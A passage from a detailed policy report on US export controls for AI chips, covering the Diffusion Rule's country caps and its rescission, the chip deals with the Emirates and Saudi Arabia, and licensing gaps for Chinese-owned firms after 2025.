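|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One approval for all permitted countries | A separate approval for each country |
| New sites and transfers | 180 days' notice before chips go to a new data centre; 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries | Only sites in the approved country |
| Conditions | The 19 requirements and no others | The 19 requirements, plus extra ones depending on the location |
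| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" | No period given in the section on national status |
| Customers | No list required | A list of current and potential customers with the application, and of current ones every six months |
| Location of chips | Covered by the site reports | Also proof that the company can verify that chips have not left the country, for instance from signal times to nearby servers |

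A company from a middle-tier country may also have needed its government's help. Under one part of the regulations, the two governments "may" seek assurances before BIS grants national status. Another part makes the company eligible only if the governments have an arrangement. If the stricter wording applied, a company in a country without one could have met every security standard and still been ineligible. The universal scheme carried some of this risk too, because BIS could stop a company from operating in a country whose arrangement with the United States had ended.

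Harithas expected local firms to have more trouble with the 19 requirements themselves. The large American cloud companies already had compliance departments and monitoring systems that made many of the requirements routine. Companies in middle-tier countries had often built their networks with Chinese equipment because it was cheap, and replacing it would have been expensive and technically difficult.

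BIS had a lot of discretion over all this. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* says it is unclear which companies and countries the regulators would have favoured for national status. If BIS had readily approved capable local firms, those firms could have controlled several large data centres in a country like Malaysia. If it had approved few, the country would have had to share out 50,000 H100s or rent from a foreign owner.

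## What were the arguments for and against the three tiers, and why was the rule dropped?

The public debate over the Diffusion Rule was short. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, and most companies had until 15 May to comply. Both sides generally agreed that China should not get the chips, but they disagreed about how much harm it would do to limit sales to other countries, and whether Chinese suppliers would gain those customers.

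### Keeping track of the chips

Before 2025 a seller could ship H100s to Malaysia or Poland without a licence, so BIS had no licence applications showing where the chips went. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, compares checking data centres under these conditions to looking for a needle in a haystack. In 2023 BIS had asked the industry for other ideas, including controls built into the chips, and got a lukewarm response. Goodrich thinks this left a worldwide licensing scheme as the only way to see where the chips were going.

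Harithas reads the caps as an admission by Washington that it couldn't police every data centre, and as an attempt to reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China. Smugglers have less to buy if most of a country's chips belong to companies that must account for them twice a year.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without smuggling any. In the same podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis calls ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. Harithas expected ByteDance to be leasing 628 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 2 kW per chip, as at the Abilene campus, that would power about 314,000 GB200s, or 16 times Malaysia's cap. No landlord could have filled such a site through ordinary licences, and a Malaysian landlord who applied for validated status would have had to give BIS a customer list.

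However, the tiers only partly addressed renting. The rule restricted rentals large enough to train the biggest closed models and allowed smaller rentals. BIS didn't restrict large-scale renting to Chinese companies more generally until November 2026, so the case for the tiers was stronger on smuggling than on remote use.

### Where the largest training sites would go

Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, permits come quickly and governments offer incentives. In 2024 that increasingly meant places such as the Gulf and Malaysia. According to Winter-Levy, officials wanted to keep American companies from moving computing power to undemocratic states outside US alliances. The ratios for universal validated end users were their main tool.

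Part of the worry was that model weights could be stolen. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who was among the best-known advocates of controlling computing power, notes in the ChinaTalk discussion that a thief who copies a model's weights no longer needs the chips that trained it. If a cluster in Saudi Arabia runs a leading American model, the weights therefore need protection as well as the hardware. The rule's security standards were meant to provide that protection, and Heim calls such explicit requirements unprecedented.

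Supporters could also argue that the ratios would require little change at first, since they roughly matched where computing power already was. Rhodium Group describes the intention as steering future growth rather than moving existing data centres. This argument is less convincing for Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Harithas thought this would probably take the company past the 7% limit for a single country.

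The argument also depended on there being somewhere else to install the chips. Patel doubted this, because the West was short of data-centre space and companies were already converting whatever buildings they could. Winter-Levy, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, thought it made sense only if the United States also reformed its permitting and energy policy.

### One approval instead of many

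The third argument was that negotiating with every country over every deal would be very slow. The Emirati company G42 had got its chips only after months of negotiation. The drafters wanted a standard bargain in which a company that met published security conditions would get its chips without negotiating for each shipment. Washington would use its near-monopoly, while it lasted, to get Chinese equipment out of foreign data centres.

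Heim argues that this could even have reduced the number of licences. Microsoft had needed a licence for each shipment to the Emirates, but a single universal approval would have covered most of the world.

That holds for the Emirates, where the procedure simplified licensing, but not for countries such as Poland, where buyers had needed no licence before and the procedure was a new burden. This partly explains why the two sides described the rule so differently.

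The approach had support in both parties. In a letter released on 2 January 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party "strongly encourage[d]" the administration to go ahead. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Rhodium Group points out that developers of closed models, including Anthropic, have a business interest in policies that hold back foreign competitors.

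### Lost sales and new paperwork

Nvidia and Oracle led the opposition. Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", and Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said it "would only weaken America's global competitiveness". Both companies stood to lose sales. Heim had never seen such a public backlash against export controls, and wondered whether the companies were describing real losses or taking the opportunity to attack a rule that the next administration might drop.

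John Villasenor's commentary for Brookings gives the economic argument in more detail. He argues that American companies invest the money from foreign sales at home, which pays for faster chips, attracts founders and students, and so keeps American products ahead. Limits on sales to about 150 countries would reduce the money available for this investment. They would also make chips scarcer and more expensive in those countries, which would benefit the few companies with universal status. Villasenor expected these companies to grow close to their regulators and press for rules that kept newcomers out. He calls the result a "centrally planned global computing economy".

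Villasenor does not estimate how large the loss would have been, and he probably overstates the effect of the 25% limit. That limit applied to the share of its own computing power that a universal company could place in middle-tier countries, whereas he describes it as a limit on shipments to them. Local buyers could still order from Nvidia under the country caps. At Harithas's price, 150 caps of about 50,000 H100s each, or 7.5 million chips in total, would amount to nearly $190 billion of sales over three years.

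Nobody could transfer one country's unused quota to another, such as from Malta to India. Demand was concentrated in a handful of countries, where the caps would have restricted sales most. So Nvidia probably would have lost some business, though much less than you would expect from the number of countries in the middle tier.

Like Harithas, Goodrich expected smaller firms to have the most trouble with the paperwork. He was unsure whether a cloud start-up in Nepal would get through it, but he also asked whether such a company should be building an AI data centre at all. Some governments were planning to spend $5–10 billion on national AI facilities, and he questioned whether there was enough demand for them.

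Amazon, Google and Microsoft didn't welcome the rule either. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, found this interesting because the rule could have eliminated many of their competitors. Goodrich answered that businesses almost never welcome new oversight, and compared them to the carmakers that once resisted seatbelts. Microsoft objected specifically to the treatment of partner countries in the middle tier, where many of its customers were.

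### Offence to partners

Winter-Levy expected the caps to matter to only a few countries. Harithas replies that this kind of reasoning "grossly understates the fallout" for Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates, whose AI plans all depended on more computing power. The two largely agree on the facts, since Harithas names only six countries, but those six included several whose cooperation Washington most wanted.

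Harithas also argued that being forbidden to try to lead in AI would hurt a country's pride more than being told it was never going to lead. He expected some middle-tier countries to "de-risk" from the United States, as Western governments recommend doing with China. They could build a modest set of their own AI systems that no foreign government could switch off. He thought this slow drift would be more dangerous to the United States than open defiance.

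The rule also gave these countries a reason to prefer open models, because BIS controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public. A developer in a middle-tier country could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. Harithas pointed out that China was the most prolific contributor to open-source AI, so the exemption might have helped Chinese developers gain influence abroad.

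Some evidence for this argument soon appeared. On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for the use of R1 as OpenAI charged for o1. Anyone with suitable hardware could also download and run R1, including on American chips.

### Would China have filled the gap?

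Nvidia, Oracle and Villasenor warned that customers refused by the United States would turn to China. This could have happened on a large scale only if Chinese companies had chips to spare and foreign buyers preferred those chips to renting from an American cloud company or waiting for a licence.

In early 2025 there was little sign of Chinese AI chips abroad. Winter-Levy reports that China's ability to export them had featured prominently in the Biden administration's deliberations, and that officials saw no evidence that it could export large numbers. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. In February, Rhodium Group's investment data showed that Huawei was building data centres abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI.

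The reasons were mostly on the supply side. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It uses older machines and repeats some steps, which produces more defective chips. Rhodium Group cites a *Financial Times* report that the share of usable Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year, which meant SMIC still threw away more than half. Huawei's smartphones competed for the same production lines. The chips also needed fast memory from South Korea. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, after Huawei had had months to stockpile it.

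Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Even if Huawei had exported every one, they would have matched, in number of chips, the H100 quotas of only four middle-tier countries. Harithas also puts Huawei's chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's.

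One planned export became public in May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The processors would have provided less than a tenth of the computing power Malaysia could have imported under its cap.

BIS also suppressed some of the demand that same month by warning companies that using Ascend chips risked violating American export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. This gave a cloud company that also wanted Nvidia's next generation a strong reason to avoid Huawei. It is hard to say how many Ascend chips buyers would have wanted without the warning.

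A more basic problem with using 2025 as a test is that the caps never took effect, so no country ran out of quota and had to look elsewhere. Low Chinese exports show that Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia that year, but not what India or Malaysia would have done in 2027, after two years of restrictions, if Chinese factories had chips to sell by then.

Both camps recognised that time favoured China. Winter-Levy wrote that American leverage might erode as Chinese production grew. *Global Compute and National Security*, a July 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, said that investment "could eventually create" a Chinese supply chain.

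BIS wrote the November rule partly to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. If they still wanted to rent it in 2026, Chinese chips were presumably still scarce at home or not good enough for the work. That makes large exports of Chinese chips that year less likely, but we can't tell from it how many Huawei and its rivals sold abroad.

The warning seems more plausible for AI models than for chips. Rhodium Group thought the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's models had already undermined the assumption that the world would build on American ones. A company in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware, so a country can become more dependent on Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips.

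### How the rule ended

Rhodium Group said in February 2025 that the Trump administration might simplify the tiers and leave more room for deals with individual countries. The administration went further and dropped the tiers. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, in an early statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

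The Bureau of Industry and Security formally announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

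These reasons closely follow what the companies and the offended partners had been saying, and Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from both. Officials did not list the risk of losing customers to Huawei among their reasons. They also did not answer the argument that BIS needed a way to see where the chips went, though the Bureau gave companies guidance on protecting their supply chains against diversion and warned them about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models.

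The administration probably also dropped the rule to allow large chip sales to the Gulf, though its announcement didn't mention this. That same week, it unveiled AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. CNAS describes a plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the basic cap allowed over three years. Keeping the caps would have made such a deal much harder, though companies with validated status could have imported some of those chips.

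BIS had dropped the rule by press release, without publishing a regulation to repeal it. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the website version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the matter a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun rescinding the framework, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

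The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule in November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the same document, BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, citing the risk that chips would be diverted, the problem the tiers were supposed to solve.

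## How did the Emirates and Saudi Arabia obtain chips without an exemption?

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia obtained chips through deals covering specific companies. Neither country was among the 18 exempted allies, and both had needed licences since November 2023. The US government's conditions became more demanding over time, from a break with Chinese suppliers in 2024 to American ownership of the main Emirati buyer in 2026.

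### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

That buyer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's Chinese shareholdings and Huawei equipment had given American officials reason to fear that chips or know-how would reach China. The company gave up both and took on an American partner.

Microsoft partnered with G42 and invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The two companies also signed what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, though it was drafted in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. It commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

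Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences for the Emirates from the Biden administration. The licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, has a TPP of 4,992. Microsoft doesn't specify how it calculated the equivalence, but if it used TPP, the total is about 6,800 H100s, or roughly a seventh of the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country.

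Microsoft keeps those chips in its own data centres and uses them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to Emirati customers. G42 had therefore changed its suppliers and sold its shareholdings at least partly in return for the use of hardware that an American company controlled.

### The agreements of May 2025

A much bigger round followed on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, when Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help operate it. The computing power is for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments promised to work together on checking customers.

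The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42's American partners in the project include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. In return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

CNAS described a plan to import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, which is consistent with a 5 GW campus. At about 2 kW per chip, each year's imports would draw about 1 GW, so filling the campus would take five years.

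Saudi Arabia's arrangements were looser. CNAS describes them as more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment spread over many agreements between companies. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund created an AI company, Humain, that same month. Nvidia said Humain planned up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, starting with a supercomputer containing 18,000 GB300 chips. In November 2025 Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia processors, some of them in the United States. Elon Musk's xAI was to be the first customer of a Saudi site of roughly 500 MW, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

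None of these announcements allowed anyone to ship a chip. Both countries were still in group D:4, so every seller still needed a licence.

### What Washington licensed in 2025

Microsoft got the first licences of the new administration in September 2025. They covered the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as GB300s. One GB300 has the TPP of twelve A100s, so that is only about 5,000 chips.

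G42 and Humain had to wait until 19 November for the U.S. Department of Commerce to authorise each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. G42 said it would run the chips under its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under Commerce guidelines (AI Spectrum India, *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

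Each company's 35,000 chips amount to 2.1 billion TPP, which is 2.7 times a middle-tier country's cap under the Diffusion Rule and a third more than the rule would have allowed a national validated end user at the end of 2025. The number is small compared with the May announcements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the need at roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so each company had permission to buy enough chips for about 70 MW.

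In the institute's memo, Mohammed Soliman favoured the deals but wanted Commerce to publish the security requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. Otherwise, a company planning a site in the Gulf could not know what it had to do to get chips or when they would arrive.

### A list of approved buyers

In July 2026 BIS largely stopped licensing shipments to the Emirates one by one. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country from group D:4 to A:5, a group of closer partners.

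Normally that would have freed every buyer in the country, apart from those with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed state. BIS made an exception and kept the licence requirement for the Emirates, then waived it for a list of approved recipients:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
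| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | Approval lapses unless they become US companies or BIS renews it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| Anyone else | No | May ask BIS to be added; the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days |

The rule does not cap the number of chips. The lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user have to be on the list, so checking the name on the purchase order isn't enough. Restrictions on military and weapons-related uses still apply.

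BIS justified the change by citing the Emirates' export controls, their investment of over $1 trillion in the United States and their help in the war with Iran. The war, which began in February 2026, probably mattered a lot. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes the Emirates' growing importance to Washington's Iran strategy, and the same rule eased exports of military equipment.

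The Emirates thus ended up with an exemption for certain buyers, most of them American. The headquarters test applies again, but with an unusual provision that lets G42 keep its privilege by becoming a US company. BIS did not define what would make it one. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that by September G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. The Diffusion Rule did not require the ruling family to give up control of its main AI company.

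BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) from a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews reposted, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The timing is awkward for the administration, but it doesn't show that the investment influenced the rule, since the Emirates' role in the war and their spending in America would have been enough reason for generous treatment.

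Saudi Arabia got no such list. Soliman, whom Hancock also interviewed, thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

### What the investment condition adds to the bill

The Emirates' promise to invest in American data centres is usually described as matching, meaning that the country must spend money in the United States as well as at home. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, made on the day G42 got its licence, the Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), named American data centres among his country's investments. Neither his statement nor the Reuters report gives a ratio, so the sums below assume one dollar spent in the United States for each dollar spent at home.

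Much then depends on whether the chips alone or the whole project must be matched. GMT8 Press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) puts 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, or nearly $29,000 each. At roughly that price, the 500,000 chips for Stargate UAE would cost about $14 billion, a little under half of the project's $30 billion.

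| What the buyer has to match | Cost at home | Investment in the US | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 35,000 licensed chips | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Only the chips in Stargate UAE | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| All of Stargate UAE | $30 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

Matching by capacity, with one American megawatt for each Emirati one, would give a result close to the table's last row. That is because most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, as Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy explain in *The Compute Coalition* (2026).

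The condition still costs the buyer less than a 100% tax would, because the buyer owns the American investment. The cost is the difference between what the money would have earned elsewhere and what it earns in America. If American data centres returned two percentage points less than the best alternative, a $30 billion match would cost $600 million a year. If the Emirates would have made the investment anyway, the condition costs them nothing and brings the United States nothing extra. That is plausible, since the country already has $1 trillion invested in America, and the Carnegie researchers' financial model puts the United States near the top of ten countries for returns on a data centre.

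The condition would be much harder for a buyer short of cash to meet, because the money has to be available up front. Humain may be short of cash. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on state money, and Humain is looking for outside capital to build its Saudi sites. No equivalent promise to match Humain's spending has been made public, although its 600,000-processor plan did include American sites. Washington later considered asking allies for investments too, and many of them have no sovereign wealth fund.

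### What exists by late 2026

Converting the licensed chips to megawatts, at 2 kW each, makes it easier to compare them with the plans:

| | Announced | Licensed in 2025 | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus (G42 and partners) | 5,000 MW | About 70 MW for G42 | Buildings for 200 MW, not yet in service |
| Humain | 1,900 to 3,000 MW by 2030 | About 70 MW | AMD systems in service, number not announced |
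| Microsoft in the Emirates | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023 to 2029 | About 10 MW | 21,500 A100 equivalents from earlier licences; later deliveries not announced |

In Abu Dhabi, G42's data-centre company Khazna finished the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in December 2026. They were entering commissioning, the testing stage before regular operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The partners had planned to bring this 200 MW online during 2026, so they will probably miss that date narrowly. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

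The two Abu Dhabi buildings have room for about 100,000 chips. The chips allowed under G42's 2025 licence would have filled roughly a third of that space, so the partners needed either the July 2026 rule or further licences to use the site fully.

The war has affected the later phases more than the first. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

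Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Both accounts could be true, since Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection.

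Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the war mainly as a risk of delay. In their model, the Emirates lead partly because they build quickly, and an 18-month delay would drop them to fourth. Interceptors and blast-resistant concrete would also add costs.

Humain is further behind its announcements. Its first reported large systems use chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and they were serving customers by the end of August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes. In October the company announced 84 MW of Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 processors. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) breaks this into two parts:

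- About 6,000 B300s, using 14 MW, with deployment due to begin in the last quarter of 2026.
- About 21,000 processors of the next generation, Vera Rubin, using 70 MW and due in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of this and Humain's own cloud the rest, subject to final agreements.

Humain did not say whether the 84 MW is part of its earlier targets or in addition to them. Even if all 27,000 processors arrive on time, they would be less than 5% of the 600,000 it announced a year earlier.

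In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for processors, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for power connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Humain is therefore preparing for large sites but has so far borrowed to buy chips for only a small one. Hancock puts its 2030 target at 1.9 GW, while Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) puts it at 3 GW. Humain says the war hasn't delayed it.

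### A way to bind the Gulf, or a transfer of power to it?

Supporters see the deals as a way to tie undecided countries to the United States. CNAS wanted Washington to draw "swing states" closer by offering them computing power, while keeping the most advanced training in the United States and making sure the Gulf never overtook it. Soliman goes further and sees the licences as a template for other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. If American companies supply the chips and run the sites, Washington has a say over who uses them, and Huawei loses a customer.

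The best evidence for this view is G42's break with China. But G42 made that break under the licence requirement of 2023, before the deals of 2025, and Washington allowed it a fairly small number of chips in return. The episode is a good argument for withholding chips until a buyer changes its behaviour, but weaker evidence that selling many more will keep the buyer loyal.

BIS published the Diffusion Rule's 19 requirements in full, but Commerce has released no such list of safeguards for G42 and Humain. The new conditions may well be at least as strict, but only the companies and the governments involved can check.

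Critics object to where the chips are going. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host AI infrastructure will influence who controls the technology and what it is used for. They want democracies to keep most of it, partly because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents and to use AI for repression. Biden's officials had reasoned similarly when they left the Gulf monarchies off the list of exempt allies. Phillips-Robins advised the Commerce Secretary at the time, so he has a stake in that policy. Soliman has a stake on the other side because he also works on AI infrastructure for the advisory firm McLarty Associates.

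Little capacity has moved so far. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the 200 MW nearing completion in Abu Dhabi only matches the capacity that the Abilene campus in Texas had a year earlier. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on the remaining 4,800 MW, which the Emirates may now build differently or later.

It also matters who controls the machines. Supporters of the Abu Dhabi campus answer critics by saying that American companies are supposed to be its main users. The July 2026 rule weakens that argument because it lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import any number of chips for their own use. Washington can still refuse them the next generation of chips, but it can't easily take back those already shipped.

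The war adds a security objection to the concerns about democracy. A data centre within range of Iranian missiles is a risky place to keep computing power that the United States might need in a crisis, no matter how friendly the host country is.

On balance, the supporters' reading fits the 2024 bargain better than the 2026 one. In 2024 Washington held back chips until G42 changed its suppliers. Now it has given up control over how many chips the listed buyers get, and its most obvious remaining leverage over G42 is the April 2027 deadline. A sale to American owners would be a bigger concession than anything the Diffusion Rule required. If BIS instead renews G42's approval without a sale, the Emirates will have kept both the company and the chips.

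## Did allies stay exempt after the 2025 rule was dropped?

In practice, allies stayed exempt. From May 2025 to November 2026, a French or Japanese company could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and with less paperwork than under the Diffusion Rule. But so could companies in Poland, India and Brazil, so the 18 allies had lost their advantage over the middle tier. The arrangement was also fragile, because BIS had told its staff not to enforce the old rule but had not repealed it, and in early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that exempted nobody.

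### What a seller needed in France, India and Vietnam

Law firms agreed about what BIS would enforce but disagreed about which rules were legally in effect. Kirkland & Ellis told clients in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) that the rules from before the Diffusion Rule continued to apply. Baker McKenzie was more cautious in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, noting that the text of the regulations had not changed but that "for compliance purposes" the announcement appeared to restore the earlier position. A year later, Pillsbury warned that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it.

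For an order of 5,000 H100s from a locally owned company, the two readings lead to these results:

| Destination | Rules from before 2025 | Text of the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| France | No licence | No licence, but the buyer signs a certification |
| India | No licence | Licence, counted towards India's cap |
| Vietnam | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, counted towards Vietnam's cap |

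The legal interpretation mattered most for India. Depending on the interpretation, a seller who shipped there without a licence in June 2025 either did nothing wrong or broke a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory still act on that shipment in 2030. The seller could respond that it had relied on a public announcement. The buyer also faced some risk, because US rules forbid using or servicing an item that the buyer knows was exported illegally.

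In May 2026, the GAO answered a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren. Commerce had argued that its press release only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO had accepted that argument from other agencies. For example, when the Education Department was lenient about late student-loan payments for a year, borrowers still owed the money and the interest. Commerce, however, had set aside a whole body of duties for everyone. The GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which suggests it was more than an internal staffing matter.

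The GAO said Commerce should have sent the decision to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it, subject to a presidential veto. Little changed for exporters. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* treated the GAO's finding as a procedural irregularity that did not change companies' position.

Even a sale to France could need a licence. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned sellers about customers who rent out chips. If a seller knew that a French cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, the seller had to apply for a licence. Kirkland & Ellis stress that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. WilmerHale likewise saw the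 new guidance as a possible source of licence requirements in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

### The gap for Chinese-owned firms

Dropping the rule had a side effect that BIS probably didn't intend. The 2023 headquarters test, which covered sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, was in § 744.23, a section of the regulations about end users. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved the test into § 742.6 as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. That requirement applied to every buyer, so it didn't need a separate clause for Chinese ones.

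BIS then announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. Read literally, this left no enforced rule requiring a licence to supply the best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, where buyers otherwise needed no licence. It was therefore open to argument whether the subsidiary needed a licence for those chips, although it clearly needed one for the weaker chips in class 3A090.b, which had stayed in the old section.

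The argument that the headquarters test no longer applied was weak. Kirkland & Ellis and Baker McKenzie had told clients in May 2025 that it still did, and BIS itself treated the test as still in force in January 2026. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. On paper, it became easier to sell an H200 to a company in Beijing than to its branch in Singapore. Still, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes confusion in the industry.

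On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test was still in force, and that its promise not to enforce the 2025 rule covered only buyers outside that test. The test also applied in allied countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris faced the same license requirement as one in Kuala Lumpur. In June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covers servers containing the chips.

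The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing previously sold chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define the phrase. BIS also did not say whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which would matter for a joint venture between, say, a Chinese and a Malaysian group.

### How many chips did Chinese firms buy?

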